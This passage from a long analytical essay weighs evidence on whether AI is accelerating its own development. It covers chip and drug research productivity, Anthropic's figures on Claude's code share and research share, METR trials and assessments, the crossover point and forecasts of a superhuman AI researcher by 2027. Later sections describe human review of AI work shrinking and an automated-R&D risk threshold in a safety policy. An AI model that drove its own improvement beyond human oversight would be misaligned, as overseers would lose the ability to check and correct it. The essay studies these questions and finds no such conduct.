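where *L* is the number of researchers, *T* is how much their tools multiply what each can do, and *D* is how hard it is to achieve another 1% of improvement. Research productivity is *T*/*D*. In the case of chips, it fell 18-fold. If tools gave no help at all, chips became 18 times harder to improve. If tools made each engineer ten times as effective, chips became 180 times harder to improve, and if a thousand times, 18,000 times harder. The growth figures are the same in all three cases.

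*Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that both trends are real and that growth depends on the balance between them. It takes the long historical acceleration as a sign that people usually get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. But it counts having more researchers as part of getting better, so this history can't show that *T* alone has grown faster than *D*.

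One way to separate the two is to hold the problem fixed and change the tools. An international project took 13 years and about $3 billion to sequence the first human genome. A laboratory can now sequence one in about a day for less than $1,000, so *T* has grown enormously on that task. Bloom and colleagues considered genome sequencing as a case study but left it out, partly because better computer chips had contributed so much to it. Guzey and colleagues reply that the same objection applies to chips, because nobody could run a modern chip factory without computers.

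But faster sequencing has not made drugs cheaper to develop. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This is partly because a new drug has to improve on the good ones doctors already have. Amdahl's law also applies, since faster sequencing does not shorten a clinical trial. A tool that greatly speeds up one step may do little for the whole job, so the evidence from fixed tasks gives only an upper limit on how much tools help.

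The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of research effort. As a field grows, it may have to hire less talented people, and more of them will work on the same idea. Research productivity would then fall even if nature had become no harder to understand. Bloom and colleagues use wages to adjust for talent, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay closely reflects it. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average American man with a four-year degree. In farming, weeds and pests evolve resistance, so some of the new researchers are needed just to stop yields from falling.

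GDP also misses some improvements in quality, which could make progress look slower than it was. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that a worker around 1800 had to work more than five hours to buy as much light as half a second's work bought in 1992. Ordinary price statistics missed most of that gain. But if they have always missed a similar share of progress, true growth is faster than official growth but has not accelerated. The error could hide an explosion only if it kept growing. The economist Chad Syverson looked for such an increase in 2017 and found that the unmeasured benefits of digital technology were too small to explain the productivity slowdown that began around 2004.

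Slow adoption is a better reason to distrust the current figures. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI little or not at all. According to Yicai, Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to gain a lot from it. Others have hired people to experiment with AI but haven't yet increased their output, which lowers their measured productivity. Economists call this the downward part of a J-curve. Today's AI could therefore be a strong amplifier and still barely affect today's statistics. Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for older tools, because scientists and engineers have used computers for over half a century, longer than the 40 years that electrification took to show up in productivity.

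### What each view leads one to expect

Tyler requires only steady exponential growth for an intelligence explosion, and both chips and the world economy since about 1950 have shown it. But keeping chips improving at the old rate took 18 times as many researchers, which is not much like the nuclear bomb in his comparison. Altman dates the start of a takeoff to the 2020s. Productivity has grown faster in this decade than in the 2010s, but too little of the improvement comes from AI to support his claim yet.

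Chollet expected exponentially growing resources to produce linear progress. Crop yields fit this prediction well, as does life expectancy since 1950, but growth in chips and in the economy as a whole has been exponential. The more cautious version of his claim, that difficulty rises about as fast as resources, has held up better than the prediction of linear progress.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that tools like Engelbart's would not cause a takeoff, so neither would be surprised that growth rates are about the same after half a century of computing. The steady rates are only weak evidence for their view, because anyone who extended the trend would have predicted them too. Yudkowsky's argument about AI that improves itself is also compatible with flat productivity until machines take over most of the research.

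Furman's best guess is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Growth of 2.5% would fit all of these views. At 10%, output per hour would double about every seven years, and Chollet would have to give up the idea that cleverer machines leave the pace of progress unchanged. That could vindicate either Tyler or Yudkowsky, depending on how much of the research people were still doing.

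## Whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement

At Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, people still choose the goals of AI research but no longer write most of the code for it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from the company's October securities filing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code before February 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The feedback loop would have changed only if each better model brought the next one sooner. The share of code Claude writes doesn't show whether that is happening, so AI might still be just one more tool, like the laptop.

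### What the shares measure

Compilers have written nearly all the world's machine code for decades, but nobody credits them with nearly all software research. Coding is only part of research, and by Amdahl's law, the time a tool saves depends on how much of the whole job it speeds up.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses the question more directly by estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would help if outsiders repeated the exercise. They also don't measure how fast the work gets done. If Claude led a quarter of the work but did it no faster than people would have, research would speed up only because staff had more time for other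 work.

*When AI builds itself* also describes tests of separate research skills. In one, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another experiment, teams of Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

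Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the tested model's next step above the researcher's in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. The rise suggests progress, but the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because it included only cases where they had chosen badly.

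### Trials and surveys of speed-up

The best way to find out whether a tool speeds people up is to randomly assign when they may use it. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, ran such a trial with open-source programmers in early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet they thought it had made them about 20% faster. That result is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

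The raw results of METR's follow-up trial showed some evidence that AI sped programmers up. METR thinks a speed-up is likely, but regards the data as very weak evidence of its size. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time programmers who ran several AI agents at once. Many programmers also did not want to work without AI, and as the tools improve, it gets harder to find a comparison group willing to do so.

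Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from surveys. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made respondents 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found a slowdown. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

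Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as without it. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence.

### From more code to faster research

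In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asks how much faster research would have to be for this to happen. Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, that their output of code rises by a factor *M*, and that AI does not help with anything else. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by

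*U* = *M*^β.

If β is one half and *M* is 8, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would allow a factor of at most 2, because half of the work gets no faster. Kwa's model allows more because extra code can partly make up for scarce thinking, for example by letting researchers run more experiments.

Kwa's best guess for the gain is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. It could be below 2 if AI writes longer code for the same result, or if people now ask for programs that are barely worth having. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

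In a newer figure reported by Infobae, engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's formula would convert this to a factor of 6.7, but with much less certainty. When *M* is 8, Kwa's estimates vary only from about 2.75 to 2.9 across a range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. When *M* is 45, the same equations and assumptions give 3.7 to 12. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter also suggests that lines of code are becoming a worse measure of useful work, unless the company changed how it counts them.

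Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because their experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress rises with the 0.55th power of the labour speed-up if the supply of chips stays the same. Researchers who were 2.8 times as fast would then make progress 1.8 times as fast, and they would need to be about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of progress.

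Cotra (2026) thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than that. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and researchers directly speed up only the algorithms. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of that, or about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she guesses that Anthropic would by now need a labour speed-up of about 10 to sustain the doubled pace. Some of its staff informally report about 12.

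### An outside estimate from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts instead with how fast the models improved. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured improvement with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

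The estimate depends on analytical choices. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Like the chess ratings that Felten used, the index also has no natural unit, so a change in its slope partly reflects the choice of scale.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

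The redactions do not seem to have made the public case look stronger than it was. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one indicator, using figures in the private version of the same report.

### How close this is to crossover

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027*, interprets METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. If the speed of research without AI is 1 and the speed with it is 1.7, AI accounts for 0.7 out of 1.7, or 41%, of the progress. By this measure, crossover comes when the speed-up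 due to AI passes 2, because AI then accounts for more than half of the progress.

METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With the same 80% share, AI would account for 19% of the progress in the first case and 58% in the second. Anthropic may therefore have already passed this point, though METR's central estimate makes that less likely than not. A related threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of progress that AI research by AI could plausibly explain. Cotra thinks the company has met it, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this early warning threshold.

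The 41% is a crude number. If Anthropic lost all its people instead of its AI, progress would nearly stop, so by the same method, people's share would be almost 100%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the contributions of people and AI multiply each other. Bostrom's definition of crossover also counts everyone else who helps to improve the system, including the engineers who design and make the chips.

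Whether the process grows explosively depends on the reinvestment factor, *k*. Crossover would not settle this, because *k* cannot be estimated from one measurement of speed. If a new model makes research 70% faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 70% more work to find, that improvement will take as long as the last one. Estimating *k* would require knowing how much several successive models each sped up research, how much harder each improvement was to find, and how long each round took.

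Lifland and colleagues have a rough version of the first of these. They pair the 1.7 for November with a speed-up of 1.2 for May, which suggests the loop is getting stronger, but two uncertain points are too few to establish a trend. On difficulty, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one that is already visible, which is that people at the company cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

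William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, so the balance between them could shift quickly. Human effort grows by only a few per cent a year, while AI effort grows faster because developers keep adding chips and better software gets more useful work out of each one. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, AI effort would still be growing more than five times as fast.

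Suppose that AI research effort starts at 1% of human effort and grows 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by 4% a year. Total effort rises by about 28% in the first year and almost sixfold in the second. Someone who looked only at the first year would think AI was just a useful new tool. But this calculation treats all research effort as interchangeable, and a million copies of a model with poor judgement might not replace one good research director. Running the copies would also use chips needed for their experiments.

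### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR's best-known measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours or can replace a person for that long.

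In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that it has reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. It previously doubled every seven months, so the percentage growth rate has risen, as it would in an accelerating explosion.

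But AI need not have caused this acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. A new method invented by people can raise the growth rate just as a self-improving loop can. Time horizon estimates for individual models have also been very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

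Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a program can check, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was good.

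### Whose proof was it?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

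"Cognitive amplification" describes the early part of the work well, when Alpöge had a sense of which way to go and Claude let him go much further. It describes the end poorly, because by then Claude was ahead of Alpöge in the reasoning. A separate program checked the Riemann proof, and checking was all that Appel and Haken had left to their computer.

The formula *A* × *T*, a person's own ability multiplied by their tools, implies that a tool achieves nothing for someone with no ability, which is true of a pencil. But if a person with little mathematics could have got the same proof by asking Claude for it, the tool would be adding its own ability instead of multiplying the user's. One could test this by running the same model with number theorists, with students and with no user at all, and comparing the results. Without such a test, the proof is best described as joint work in which the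 person contributed more at first and the machine contributed more later.

Ashby's crane driver could say he had lifted the load, because nobody else had decided what to lift or where to put it. Alpöge could say something similar, and judged by what a person can achieve with tools, he did better than anyone in the previous 167 years of work on the problem. But an argument that gives him all the credit would also give a patron all the credit for a cathedral he paid for.

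The proof is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics but only indirect evidence of self-improvement. Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not in itself make Claude better at building its successor, and Yudkowsky would not count it as "reinvestable improvement". A computer can also check each step of such a proof, so the result does not contradict METR's finding about judgement.

### Are people leaving the loop gradually?

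Tyler expected machines to write most of the code while people reviewed it less and less, and he was right about the order. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are added to the codebase, and the rate at which staff correct Claude or take over from it has fallen steadily for a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which agents can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

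"Gradually" fits less well, because Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few per cent to over 90% in about a year and a half, and the share of research it led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Tyler also doubted that progress would suddenly speed up once people were no longer involved. Nobody can test that yet, because people still choose the goals.

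### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

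They reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group says that the METR report influenced it more than any other single source, so the doubts about the 80% also apply to its forecast.

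In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. This may be surprising, since two of them wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. But they do not assume that such automation would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

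Some of this is compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast, since AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies while hospitals and law firms change slowly. The main disagreement is over research taste, which Lifland and colleagues treat as a skill that improves along a trend. Anthropic's test of next steps gives that view some support. METR's failed evaluation designs support Kapoor and his co-authors, because designing a good evaluation is a small piece of the open-ended work that AI would have to take over. If models can produce evaluations that METR's researchers want to use by mid-2027, the case for a chasm will be much weaker.
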